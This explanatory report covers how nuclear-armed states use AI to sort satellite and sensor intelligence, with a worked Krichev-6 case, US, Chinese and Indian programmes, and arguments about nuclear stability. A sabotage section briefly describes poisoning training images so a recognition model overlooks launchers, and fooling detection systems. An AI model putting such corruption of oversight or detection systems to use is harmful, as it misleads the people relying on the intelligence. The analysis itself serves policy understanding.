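# AI-enabled intelligence gathering by nuclear-armed states and its vulnerability to sabotage

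## How AI turns sensor data into intelligence, and why nuclear forces hide

Nuclear-armed states watch each other's forces with satellites, radars, radio receivers and underwater microphones, and they now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort the data. Militaries call this work intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025), reports that all nine are modernising their arsenals and investing in military AI. Better searching matters more for nuclear weapons than for most others because many nuclear weapons are safe only while a rival does not know where they are. The AI software is also a new target that a rival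 can try to fool or break.

### One garrison, from camera to leader

In December 2025 the president of Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko, announced that Russia's Oreshnik, a truck-mounted missile that can carry nuclear warheads as far as Paris and London, had arrived in his country. He did not say where it was. In *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, Duitsman, Eveleth and Lewis used commercial satellite pictures to propose a location, the disused Krichev-6 airfield, five kilometres from the Russian border. They describe people looking at pictures and reading speeches, and mention no trained model. The case therefore helps show what AI would and wouldn't replace in the intelligence pipeline, the chain from a sensor to a decision-maker.

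The first step is collecting images. Most of them came from Planet Labs, whose roughly 200 satellites can together photograph much of the Earth every day, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. Customers who want sharper images have to request a particular place. Planet's datasheet *Defense & Intelligence* offers pixels 50 centimetres across and up to ten captures a day of certain areas. At that resolution, a 20-metre vehicle is about 40 pixels long.

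The satellite then has to radio its data to a ground station, a step called the downlink. Planet quotes up to eight hours from capture to publication. That delay matters little when monitoring a construction site, but a missile on a truck can move in that time. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), who used to direct analysis at the US agency responsible for satellite imagery, argues that processing everything on the ground adds delay, strains bandwidth and creates single points of failure. She wants models to run on the satellites themselves, so that they send less data and send the important data first.

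On the ground the pictures go into an archive, which mattered a good deal at Krichev. Old images showed a small lumber mill on the airfield from 2020 until the first half of August 2025, when crews cleared most of it away and began building fast. An archive also helps with pictures too blurred to read alone. Arms Control Wonk (2016) compared an indistinct object on a Chinese launch pad with a sharp image from two years earlier, which showed a missile launcher in roughly the same spot. The comparison raised confidence that the indistinct object was also a launcher.

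Detection is the next step, and the one that AI changes most. In a typical arrangement, which the satellite company Maxar described in 2020, recognition software pulls each new image from the archive, marks objects of military interest and passes the results to analysts. Maxar's satellites were then collecting more than 70 terabytes of images a day, far more than people could look through. At Krichev, the clue was a completely rebuilt railhead. Bases of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces have secure railheads, while army units with shorter-range missiles generally do without them. There was also a new fenced compound, built across the old runway. Duitsman and colleagues judged it too small for a full regiment of twelve launchers and guessed that it was meant for two or three.

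Analysts call combining sources "fusion". Here, much of the information came from Lukashenko's own remarks. He had mentioned some thirty candidate sites, but Belarus has only 15 former Soviet bases for missiles of this class, so the list had to include other places, such as old airfields. He had also said he preferred somewhere near Russia's Smolensk region and denied that the missiles were near Slutsk, where earlier press reports had put them. In February 2026, RFE/RL added another source in *Satellite Imagery Points To Possible Russian Oreshnik Missile Site In Belarus* (2026), matching six vehicles in a new satellite image to vehicles in an official Russian video.

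The last two stages are the analyst's report and the leader's decision. In Reuters' *Russia likely placing new hypersonic missiles at former airbase in Belarus* (2025), Lewis and Eveleth were 90 percent certain of their finding, and an unnamed source told the agency that it broadly matched US intelligence. The defence publisher Janes also named Krichev-6 as the probable site. *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus* (Terajima, 2026) reports a September 2026 statement by Ukraine's military intelligence chief that a Russian brigade with Oreshniks was in Belarus, but it gives no location, so the public case for Krichev-6, though strong, still rests on inference. A leader who receives such a report can protest, move forces, add the site to a target list or do nothing.

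### What a trained model does

A vision model is a program that turns a picture into a score using a very large number of adjustable values. To train one, people collect pictures and label each one as showing a missile site or not. The program scores each picture, and a training procedure measures how far the score is from the label and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the scores are mostly right, though nobody has written down a rule for what a missile site looks like.

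Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, give an unusually complete account of this for a military target. They trained a model on 101 Chinese air-defence missile sites and 404 negative examples, which they took five kilometres north, south, east and west of the sites so that the model would have to distinguish a site from the surrounding countryside. They then ran it over about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China that were not in the training data. Software cut the images of this area into about 19.7 million overlapping squares. The model gave each square a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the team kept those that scored above 0.9.

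A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 percent chance that a missile site is there only if someone has checked the model's scores against reality in the kind of terrain where it is working. The score reflects how the picture compares with the training examples, and a model can give a high score to something quite unlike any of them. When Lewis and Eveleth said 90 percent, they were giving a judgement they could defend by pointing to a railhead and a fence.

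The search found all 16 known sites but also produced 338 false positives, so only about one alert in 22 was real. In tests on labelled images, the same model had correctly rejected more than 99 percent of those without missile sites. But missile sites are so rare that even a tiny error rate, applied to millions of squares of ordinary farmland and suburb, produces far more mistakes than there are sites. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99 percent accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres of half-metre imagery. Their model dates from 2020, and a newer one might well have a lower error rate, but the rarity of the sites would still raise the share of its alerts that were false.

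To reduce false alarms, the team trained further models to recognise the parts of a site, such as launch pads and missile vehicles, and checked each candidate for them. One way of combining the results cut false positives from 338 to 39 and kept all 16 real sites. A stricter way cut them to 11 but missed one real site, a false negative. Someone has to weigh both kinds of error when choosing between these settings. A missed nuclear launcher could survive to fire back, and a false positive could waste an attack or start a scare.

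The software is still useful. In an earlier search of the same area, human reviewers checked some 2,100 machine-generated candidates in about 42 minutes, 81 times faster than searching the whole area by eye. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a cloud-based system that searched 119,000 square kilometres for gas wells in two hours. But wells and air-defence sites stay in place, and the air-defence sites also have a distinctive layout. A missile truck is harder to find because it can move and, under trees, shows no such layout.

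Pierson distinguishes two tasks for such models. Change detection compares new images with a baseline and flags differences, such as a lumber mill disappearing and a railhead taking shape at Krichev. Object tracking, which she calls persistent object monitoring, follows a particular vehicle or ship from place to place. Tracking is much harder because observations must be frequent enough that the object can't slip away or swap places with a similar one between them. Commercial services mostly sell change detection. Planet's *Aircraft Detection*, for instance, counts large parked aircraft on the world's airfields almost daily and sends an alert when the number is unusual. The US military's Project Maven, which began in 2017 with drone video, is the best-known government use of object detection.

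Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can search thousands of documents for a place name, translate intercepted messages or foreign news, and summarise the results. At Krichev such a model could have gathered and translated Lukashenko's remarks in minutes. It could also have made a mistake that is easy to overlook. His remark about Slutsk was a denial, and a summary that dropped the "not" would have sent the search to the wrong town. SIPRI warns that hallucinations, fluent statements with no basis in the model's sources, could lead a military to misidentify a threat.

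Analysts are supposed to catch such mistakes. Pierson argues that US agencies still rely too heavily on manual work, and she wants machines to make the first pass by default. She also concedes that there is little doctrine on how analysts should handle a model's confidence score or convey its uncertainty in the finished report. A leader may therefore read "probable launcher" without knowing whether "probable" reflects an analyst's judgment or a model's score passing a threshold.

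### What each sensor can see

No model can recover what the sensor never recorded, and each kind of sensor has its own blind spots.

| Sensor | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Optical camera | Sunlight off the ground: shape, colour, shadow | Anything in darkness, beneath cloud or under a roof |
| Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) | Echoes of its own radar pulses, by day or night and through cloud | Colour and markings; objects inside most buildings |
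| Infrared | Heat, above all the exhaust of a missile at launch | Objects as cool as their surroundings; much of what lies under thick cloud |
| Signals receivers | Radio and radar transmissions, and often their direction | Units that keep radio silence; the content of well-encrypted messages |
| Sonar | Sound in water: machinery noise, or the echo of a pulse | Quiet submarines at a distance or in noisy seas |

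Cloud limited what optical satellites could show at Krichev. When Duitsman and colleagues published in late December, their newest sharp, cloud-free images were a month old, and coarser ones from that week showed only that construction had continued. SAR works through cloud and in darkness. A SAR image studied by Janes analysts, taken just after 10 p.m. on 14 December 2024, shows 26 probable launchers for China's DF-26 missile outside a Beijing factory. A SAR image from September had shown 59. The analysts inferred that China's rocket force had probably taken delivery of the other 33. Comparing images in this way is called change detection, but finding out where the launchers went would have required tracking them.

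Submarines need a different sensor altogether, because light and radar waves barely penetrate seawater. Sound travels well in it, so navies listen.

### Why silos stand in the open and other missiles hide

A missile silo is an underground tube with a heavy lid, and it never moves. Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), has used satellite photographs to follow the rebuilding of the silos near Kozelsk in western Russia. That field used to have 60 silos spread over roughly 2,300 square kilometres. Because silos can't be hidden, their owner hardens them with enough concrete and steel that an attacker must land a warhead very close to each one, and spaces them far enough apart that one warhead can't destroy two.

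A mobile launcher has no such armour. A nuclear explosion some distance away can wreck it, so it is protected by the attacker not knowing where to aim. Army Recognition's *Russia drills deployment of mobile RS-24 Yars nuclear missiles across Siberia* lists what the crews of Russia's truck-mounted Yars practise: frequent movement, decoys, concealment and a quick exit from the garrison. The garrison itself does not hide the launchers well. FAS's *A Rare Look Inside a Russian ICBM Base* describes one near Novosibirsk where Yars launchers stood in the open under camouflage covers, which the crews sometimes changed from green to white well before any snow had fallen. A rival that discovers a garrison like Krichev-6 therefore learns where launchers are normally kept, but they would presumably leave in a crisis. A ballistic-missile submarine on patrol also relies on not being found, and it has a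 whole ocean to hide in.

Hiding and hardening nuclear forces protects a state's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. If every state expects enough of its opponent's weapons to survive such an attack, no state gains by striking first. The result is strategic stability, which SIPRI defines as a situation in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to start a nuclear war with a first strike. Expectations about which weapons would survive depend on what each side believes about the other's sensors and software, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

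States rely on two further systems to detect an attack and respond to it. Early warning consists of satellites that detect the heat of missile launches and radars that track incoming missiles. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) carries the warning to leaders and their orders to the forces. Automation in this field is far older than modern AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) describes a US computer network of the late 1950s that combined data from hundreds of radars to direct the defence against Soviet bombers.

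Nuclear and conventional forces often share this equipment, an overlap specialists call entanglement. US early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An attacker who interferes with one to gain an advantage in a conventional war also weakens nuclear warning, and the victim can't easily tell which effect the attacker intended.

### Espionage, deception and sabotage

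A rival can work against an intelligence pipeline in several ways, and they differ in what they do to it.

Espionage takes information and leaves the system running. A spy who copies a recognition model and its training images from a server could learn, for example, that the model relies heavily on railheads, and which sites its owner already knows about. Espionage mainly targets storage, the model and finished reports, though an eavesdropper can also intercept the downlink. SIPRI notes that an adversary who extracts sensitive data from a military model could use that data to locate and target facilities or people.

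Deception works before the first stage, by changing the landscape that the sensor records, so no one has to enter the system. At Krichev, construction crews poured a large concrete pad at the end of the runway and then covered it with dirt, presumably to hide it, but a satellite had already photographed the bare concrete. Deception can also involve adding things to the landscape. Ivan Kirichevskiy, a Ukrainian weapons specialist, told RFE/RL that the vehicles at Krichev might belong to an Oreshnik unit, but that Russia could also have built a fake position there.

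Sabotage means corrupting, disabling or destroying any part of the pipeline. An attacker might jam a downlink, wipe an archive or tamper with training images so that the model overlooks a certain kind of launcher, a technique called data poisoning. In an example given by SIPRI, a state suffers a cyberattack on a space system that supports both its conventional and nuclear weapons, and responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

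When a launcher that was on the screen yesterday is missing today, an analyst may not be able to tell why. It may have driven into the forest or gone under a net, which is ordinary behaviour for a force trying to survive. Or someone may have altered the AI model, in which case the analyst's own side is under attack.

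## What official records show nuclear-armed states doing

Sabotaging an AI model matters only if a state relies on it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the nine nuclear-armed states rely on AI models, because most of the work is secret, and the public evidence varies in reliability. An official statement shows what a government wants people to believe, and usually focuses on successes. A budget line or contract is better evidence that a programme exists, because someone is paying for it, but the system may never have worked. A technical paper can show that a method works on the data chosen for the test. A press report based on unnamed officials may be the only source on a secret programme, but outsiders can rarely check it.

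*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a SIPRI survey, found that of the three countries, the United States publishes the most official material on AI and nuclear forces, with China a distant second. It also found that Indian officials are reluctant to discuss the subject.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over soon afterwards and is still the main contractor.

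Maven's computer-vision models find and label objects in images and video. Users see those labels on a map in the Maven Smart System, software built on Palantir's platform, together with radar data, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In 2022 the Biden administration gave the imagery work to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses US satellite pictures, and gave the Smart System's licences and text functions to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* dates the transfer to January 2023, so 2022 is probably the date of the decision.

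This split explains why sources appear to conflict on when Maven became a programme of record, meaning a formally approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. In May 2025, Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* already called NGA's imagery programme a programme of record. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that the Smart System would become one too, and gave officials 30 days to move its oversight to the Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget for the Smart System and a companion battle-management platform. That sum doesn't show what Maven alone costs, but it is strong evidence that the Pentagon means to keep the system.

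The figures for its output are less reliable. In May 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that the agency was using AI to sift through "millions" of detections a day. MeriTalk (2025), a trade outlet, printed "detectors", evidently by mistake. It also reported more than 20,000 active users and an increase in the ceiling on Palantir's contract to $1.3 billion through 2029. CSIS more recently extrapolated a figure of roughly 80,000 users from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

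Language models process these detections. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. An analyst trying to learn a missile unit's routine does much the same. The Smart System's language models have come from a single company, Anthropic. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the limits it set on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove its models from their Pentagon work. Anthropic has challenged the label in court. The dispute involved no enemy, but it exposed how much the system depended on one supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, conceded that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch.

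Most of this work serves conventional war. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. NGA's next goals are more closely related to nuclear forces. Whitworth told Defense One that new models should detect not only known objects but also anomalies, such as an adversary's truck in an unexpected place or a weapons facility that suddenly becomes very busy or very quiet. Another NGA programme, ASPEN, began in May 2023 and is meant to establish a rival's normal pattern of activity and anticipate events "left of launch", meaning before a missile is launched. Whitworth described ASPEN as only partly based on AI.

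### The search for hidden launchers

The most direct evidence of AI being developed to track nuclear missiles is a press report. *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* (Stewart, 2018), published by Reuters, reported that the US military was funding secret research into using AI to track mobile launchers and anticipate the launch of nuclear-capable missiles. The article cites more than half a dozen sources, including US officials who declined to be named.

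Budget documents support part of the account, showing that the Trump administration wanted to more than triple funding for one of the programmes, to $83 million. They also include plans to extend the launcher work to the rest of the Pentagon's "4+1" problems, which usually means China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups. Other details are less well supported, as only one person told Stewart about a pilot project focused on North Korea, and only one official told him that an early prototype was already being tested.

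The project searched for patterns and anomalies in data the intelligence agencies kept in a commercial cloud service, including images from radar that can penetrate storms and foliage. Warning of a launch would give diplomats time to act, or the military more time to destroy the missile on the ground. "We should be doing everything in our power to find that missile," one official said. Destroying the missile on the ground is counterforce if it carries a nuclear warhead, whatever the attacker's reasons.

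Stewart's named sources were more cautious. William Roberts, who led NGA's work on automation, said its researchers had made progress in getting AI to tell whether a target was present. He declined to discuss specific programmes, though NGA had said it used AI to scan 12 million images. Steven Walker, director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said people still had to review the results "because these systems can be fooled". In an interview for Texas Standard's *The Pentagon will use artificial intelligence to find nuclear missiles*, Stewart said the work had gone from a concept to an early prototype, and that people might eventually trust it enough to use it in a war room.

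Some officials expected parts of the programme to be usable in the early 2020s. NGA's page on its AI work doesn't mention it. The omission doesn't show whether the Pentagon cancelled the programme, folded it into Maven or kept it secret.

### Satellites that machines direct and read

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates US spy satellites, has been changing the data available to the models. In May 2026 the NRO (2026) announced that it had added more than 200 satellites of various sizes, and that human operators would not be able to keep up with such growth. More satellites can observe the same place more often, which is necessary for tracking a moving vehicle. The NRO (2025) had already said that users could receive data in minutes instead of hours, though with less detail.

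AI is supposed to manage this satellite fleet as well as interpret its images. In Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 and counting satellites* (2025), Chris Scolese, then director of the National Reconnaissance Office, described the goal. A user would ask in plain English how many ships were in the Taiwan Strait, and software would choose where and when to point which satellites, then combine the results into one report. Counting ships is much easier than finding a missile truck under trees. But ExecutiveGov's *Povak* reports that a recent launch, NROL-172, extended the satellites' support for ground moving target indication, a technique for detecting moving vehicles, which would help find trucks, including missile launchers.

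The NRO may go further and design satellites around the needs of algorithms. A senior official there raised the possibility, according to a SpaceNews report summarised in Arabic in Lebanon24's *هل يعيد الذكاء الاصطناعي تصميم الأقمار التجسسية؟* ("Will AI redesign spy satellites?"). If software does the reading, each satellite may not need the expensive equipment that produces pictures fit for human eyes, and the NRO could afford more of them. This evidence is second-hand, and the idea has no contract behind it. Such a design would, however, change how analysts catch mistakes. Anyone who doubted the Krichev finding could look at the picture and see a railhead, but an analyst who doubted a finding based on data made for a machine might need other software to check it.

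The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) also uses AI to protect its own systems. Edwards (2026), in *Chris Scolese on AI's Role in NRO's Space-Based Intel Capability Delivery*, reports that the uses Scolese described include detecting anomalies in space and ground operations, which can be signs of a cyberattack.

### How much people still do by hand

Pierson wrote at the start of 2026 that US analysts still mostly scan images, identify objects and judge changes themselves. These announcements could therefore lead readers to overestimate how much of the work machines do. Demonstrations keep succeeding, but few become permanent systems.

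She thinks the technology is good enough and blames the institutions, starting with their data. Intelligence work needs many labelled pictures, and someone has to vouch for where each one came from and whether its label is right. Targeting requires more detail, because an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while someone choosing targets may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. The enemy also keeps modifying and disguising its equipment. NGA seems to agree that labels are a bottleneck, since it has planned to spend more than $700 million on having people annotate images.

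Classification makes the shortage worse. The relevant pictures are kept in separate compartments at different levels of secrecy, and the developers who need them to retrain a model are often not authorized to see them. This is presumably a severe problem for nuclear forces, because the most useful pictures of a rival's launchers are likely to be among the most secret.

Accountability also slows adoption. Analysts answer personally for judgements that may lead to military action, so they hold a model to a higher standard than they hold each other. They expect it to be accurate, explainable and resistant to deliberate deception. Pierson calls this risk management and doesn't expect it to change until agencies write rules on machine uncertainty, which they still lack. She also mentions analysts' worries about the value of their own work if machines examine the material first, and purchasing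 rules that prevent a model from being updated after approval, so it becomes outdated as the enemy adapts.

Pierson is arguing for faster adoption, which gives her a reason to stress how slow it has been. But she directed analysis at NGA, and the agency's own page quotes its deputy director, Brett Markham, as saying that there was "more work to be done" before full adoption. Her account is compatible with Whitworth's millions of detections, because a model can draw any number of boxes on images while analysts go on checking the sites they care about by eye. Her paper predates Feinberg's decision on the Smart System, which addresses one of her complaints by giving a successful project permanent funding but does nothing about secrecy or labels.

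### China

China's official documents contain little about AI in nuclear intelligence. A government white paper of November 2025 lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is building for its nuclear forces, but the passage doesn't mention AI. Most of what Saalman reports about the warning system comes from a 2024 study for an American body, the China Aerospace Studies Institute. The study describes China's alleged development of early-warning satellites and over-the-horizon radars. Saalman writes that AI would "ostensibly" help sort their data, which is only an inference, though a reasonable one.

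Technical work and press reports suggest that Chinese engineers are also interested in using AI to identify and track targets. CASIC, a state aerospace company, began research in 2015 on recognising targets with deep learning and on combining data from several radars. The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which are harder to track than ordinary warheads because they manoeuvre in flight.

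Contracts provide stronger evidence. In 2020, Chinese military units and space institutes ordered onboard satellite systems for analyzing images and combining data from several sources. The branch of the military then responsible for space and cyber operations bought an "intelligent analysis" system for geographic data, and one of its units ordered software to process text in several languages. The army also bought data drawn from documents about foreign military equipment. Saalman takes these purchases from a 2021 study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, so they show what China was buying some years ago. In her account, none of the contracts specifies nuclear forces as the target.

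Saalman's most striking claims about Chinese satellites need more caution. She reports that in April 2022 China equipped Jilin-1, a commercial satellite, with AI that identified small objects with 95 percent precision. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the objects are in the test pictures, as the false alarms from Cannaday and colleagues' missile-site detector showed. Saalman also writes that a Chinese AI-powered satellite tracked the US aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in May 2022, and that details emerged in May 2024 of Taijing-4 03, a radar satellite, photographing the US naval base at Norfolk. The events may have happened, but her footnote for both cites an Asia Times article of 11 April 2022, which is too early to be evidence for them as she dates them.

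Simulation is less directly involved in gathering intelligence, but it is relevant to how commanders use it. The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which Saalman lists among institutions with pronounced nuclear-force functions, has published research on generative AI and on simulating debris clouds with deep learning. DataExa, a military supplier, sells an AI war-gaming simulator called AlphaWar. According to press reports, military researchers have connected an experimental AI system to two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies.

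The undersea record is mostly about vehicles that could carry sensors. China's military ordered autonomous underwater vehicles in 2020. One Chinese model, the ZF-01, can apparently dive to 100 metres while towing a string of underwater microphones. The navy also gave an ocean-mapping contract to StarTest Marine, whose catalogue includes a sonar vehicle that an outside analyst suggests could be used to look for submarines in a crisis. A Chinese firm proposed a network of submarine detectors called the "Underwater Great Wall" in 2016, but Saalman describes China's pursuit of it as "alleged".

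A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, names AI and better sensors among the advances that threaten US missile submarines. It suggests exploring truck-mounted missiles as a supplement to the submarines. The Pentagon's secret programme had been trying to find missile trucks of this kind.

Pierson gives the most confident account of Chinese practice. She writes that China continuously and automatically tracks ships and construction across the South China Sea by combining satellite images with coastal sensors and ships' own radio signals, and that it feeds the results directly into command systems. She relies on open-source reporting and uses China as a warning to Washington, so she may somewhat overstate what Chinese systems can do. Her account also concerns ships and building sites, which are easier to watch than forces designed to stay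 hidden.

### India

Saalman finds less on India, and little of it concerns nuclear intelligence. In 2018, a defence ministry task force mentioned nuclear warfare as an area for AI but gave no specifics. A long official list of military AI applications, published in July 2022, includes surveillance and intelligent monitoring but does not contain the word "nuclear". When Indian officials discuss AI surveillance, they mostly mean using drones to watch the borders for incursions, terrorism and smuggling. Those borders are with China and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, so a system built to spot infiltrators could also detect military units.

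The clearest official statement about India's use of AI in its nuclear-capable missile programme came in February 2025, when the director of a defence laboratory said that the laboratory was using AI to streamline missile production, including variants that can carry nuclear warheads. This use is not directly related to locating other countries' missiles.

For reconnaissance, Saalman points to the Rafale, a French-built fighter that outside researchers list among India's nuclear forces. She writes that India's version has a processor from the French company Thales that handles airborne images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. One article she cites for this, from November 2024, is about an upgrade to the aircraft's targeting pod. India already had all its Rafales by then, so it is uncertain whether they carry the processor.

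Indian companies are also developing underwater vehicles. Larsen & Toubro showed three in 2020, one of which could stay underwater for eight hours at depths of up to 1,500 feet. Saalman lists monitoring nuclear vessels as a potential use. Missile submarines can patrol for weeks, so a vehicle with an eight-hour limit would suit a harbour approach or a narrow strait better than the open ocean.

### The other six states

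Saalman's survey does not cover the other six nuclear-armed states, and the American, Chinese and Indian material mentions them mostly in passing. An earlier SIPRI study mapped AI and nuclear forces by country, but it dates from 2020.

| State | What there is | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| France | AI upgrades to Mirage aircraft for targeting and tactical reconnaissance; the Thales image processor for the Rafale | Trade press, cited by Saalman |
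| Israel | Computer vision that detects changes and tracks people and vehicles in conventional operations | Press reports, cited by Pierson |
| Russia | A US congressman's remark in 2018 that Russia was "definitely pursuing" similar technology | A rival's politician, quoted by Stewart |
| United Kingdom | Use of the Maven Smart System by NATO allies, whom CSIS does not name | Research institute |
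| North Korea | Its launchers as the subject of a US pilot project | One unnamed source, quoted by Stewart |
| Pakistan | Its forces and border as subjects of Indian surveillance | Survey by Saalman |

None of these entries shows a state using AI against another's nuclear forces, and North Korea and Pakistan appear only as places that others watch. The lack of documents is weak evidence that the six are doing little, particularly for states that publish little about their forces. Russia has a large satellite and radar network and an obvious interest in American submarines. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to publish a document on how AI supports them.

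### Accuracy, and use against nuclear forces

Even the American record is not enough to judge how well the models work. An outsider would need their rates of false positives and false negatives in the terrain and weather where they would have to search. NGA says Maven's models have improved to "meet or exceed" human performance, but gives no error rate. Whitworth told Defense One that the delay between an object appearing and the software detecting it had fallen by 80 percent, but did not say what it had been before. The number of detections is no guide to quality either, since it could rise if the models improved or if someone lowered the score at which they raise an alert.

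NGA and the NRO both test their AI models. By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one of them from Maven, under a new scheme with formal criteria for accuracy and reliability. That is a small number for an agency that handles millions of detections a day, though it may have accredited more since. The NRO has built a separate computing environment for testing AI models, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* (2026).

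This material also does not show any AI system finding another state's nuclear launcher or submarine. The US energy department says AI helps it detect illicit nuclear activities around the world, but this means catching new weapons programmes and smuggling, not locating existing arsenals. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US nuclear forces, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions while people kept control over the use of nuclear weapons. He spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that much of the work still lay ahead.

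A state that could find its rival's launchers would keep quiet so that the rival didn't change how it hid them, and one that had tried and failed might also keep quiet so that the rival went on worrying. Military planners therefore have to prepare for what the other side might be able to do, and may act without waiting for proof. In August 2018, two months after Stewart described the American launcher-finder as an early prototype, Chen and Zhu of Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that AI reconnaissance had already increased Chinese and Russian fears for their mobile missiles. According to Saalman's summary, they discussed how a state in that position could respond by attacking the enemy's detection devices, using adversarial networks and employing strategic deception.

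## The arguments that AI intelligence makes nuclear war more or less likely

Chen and Zhu could cite only the fear of a system that finds launchers, not a working example. Specialists disagree about whether such fears, and the systems behind them, make nuclear war more likely, and they have little evidence to settle the question. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim yet. Most of the debate rests on reasoning, and four arguments recur. Better tracking may frighten the state whose forces it exposes. Better intelligence may reassure all sides. AI may help states hide their forces as much as it helps others find them. An attack on a shared sensor may look like the start of a nuclear war. More than one of these arguments can be right, for different states and at different times.

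### Better tracking and the fear of losing the deterrent

The best-known version of the tracking argument comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, wrote it up after three workshops in 2017 that brought nuclear specialists together with AI researchers. Laid out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

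1. A state's mobile missiles and submarines are safe because its rivals don't know where they are.
2. AI helps rivals find them, or the state believes that it does.
3. A state that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike will scatter them, build more of them or get ready to fire them sooner.
4. Those precautions make nuclear war more likely.

Analysts widely agree that hiding protects missile trucks and submarines, but they disagree about whether AI can find them. RAND's modelling suggested that tracking mobile launchers well enough to destroy them would be very difficult. Geist and Lohn don't find this especially reassuring, because a state that fears for its weapons reacts to what it believes its rival can do. They suggest that a search system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works, presumably because neither side would know how a first strike would turn out.

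Beliefs about AI are also unusually easy to get wrong. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that a government can count a rival's ships and missiles but has no comparable way to measure how good the rival's AI models are. It also cites the Cold War "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead over the United States that turned out not to exist but still fed the tensions behind the Cuban missile crisis.

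The best evidence that frightened states change their forces comes from Russia. In the late 1980s an American research project called SAPE tried to use the AI of the day to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles. Around 2000, according to Geist and Lohn, Moscow still thought it could rely on mobile missiles and scrap the big silo-based ones it had inherited. Later it grew anxious about American tracking and returned to large silo missiles with the new Sarmat. Silos are unlikely to survive an attack, so Russia would have to launch Sarmat while the attack was under way. In 2015 Russian television also showed, supposedly by accident, plans for Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to get past American defences. Fear of American missile defences contributed to these decisions too. According to Geist and Lohn, recent progress in AI made it possible for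 the drone to steer itself and also helped push Russia back towards older kinds of weapon such as Sarmat. They don't say how much of the change was due to AI and how much to Russia's other worries about American weapons.

The last step of the argument, from precautions to war, is the weakest because the three precautions have such different effects. Building more weapons costs money and may start an arms race, but a bigger hidden force is harder to destroy, so it could restore the owner's confidence. Scattering launchers protects them, but a rival that sees them leave their garrisons during a crisis may conclude that they are about to fire. Getting ready to fire early is the worst of the three because it leaves so little time to discover that an alarm is false. Geist and Lohn consider a threat of automatic retaliation ideal for deterring an attack out of the blue, but they call it "a recipe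 for disaster" in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces around to show resolve.

Horowitz gives the most persuasive reply. An attacker would have to locate nearly all the launchers at the same moment, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, all while the defender was trying to hide them. So much could go wrong that a leader would probably hesitate. This is a good reason to doubt that better tracking will lead anyone to strike first. It is less reassuring for the defender, which has to plan for a rival who doesn't hesitate, or who uses the threat of attack to win concessions without ever intending to carry it out.

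An attacker has a far better chance of finding an arsenal of a few dozen launchers than one of hundreds of launchers and several submarines. Geist and Lohn write that the United States is interested in tracking a minor power's mobile missiles, which fits the pilot project focused on North Korea that Stewart's source described. But they add that Russia and China fear the same technology will develop into a threat to them.

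### Better intelligence as reassurance

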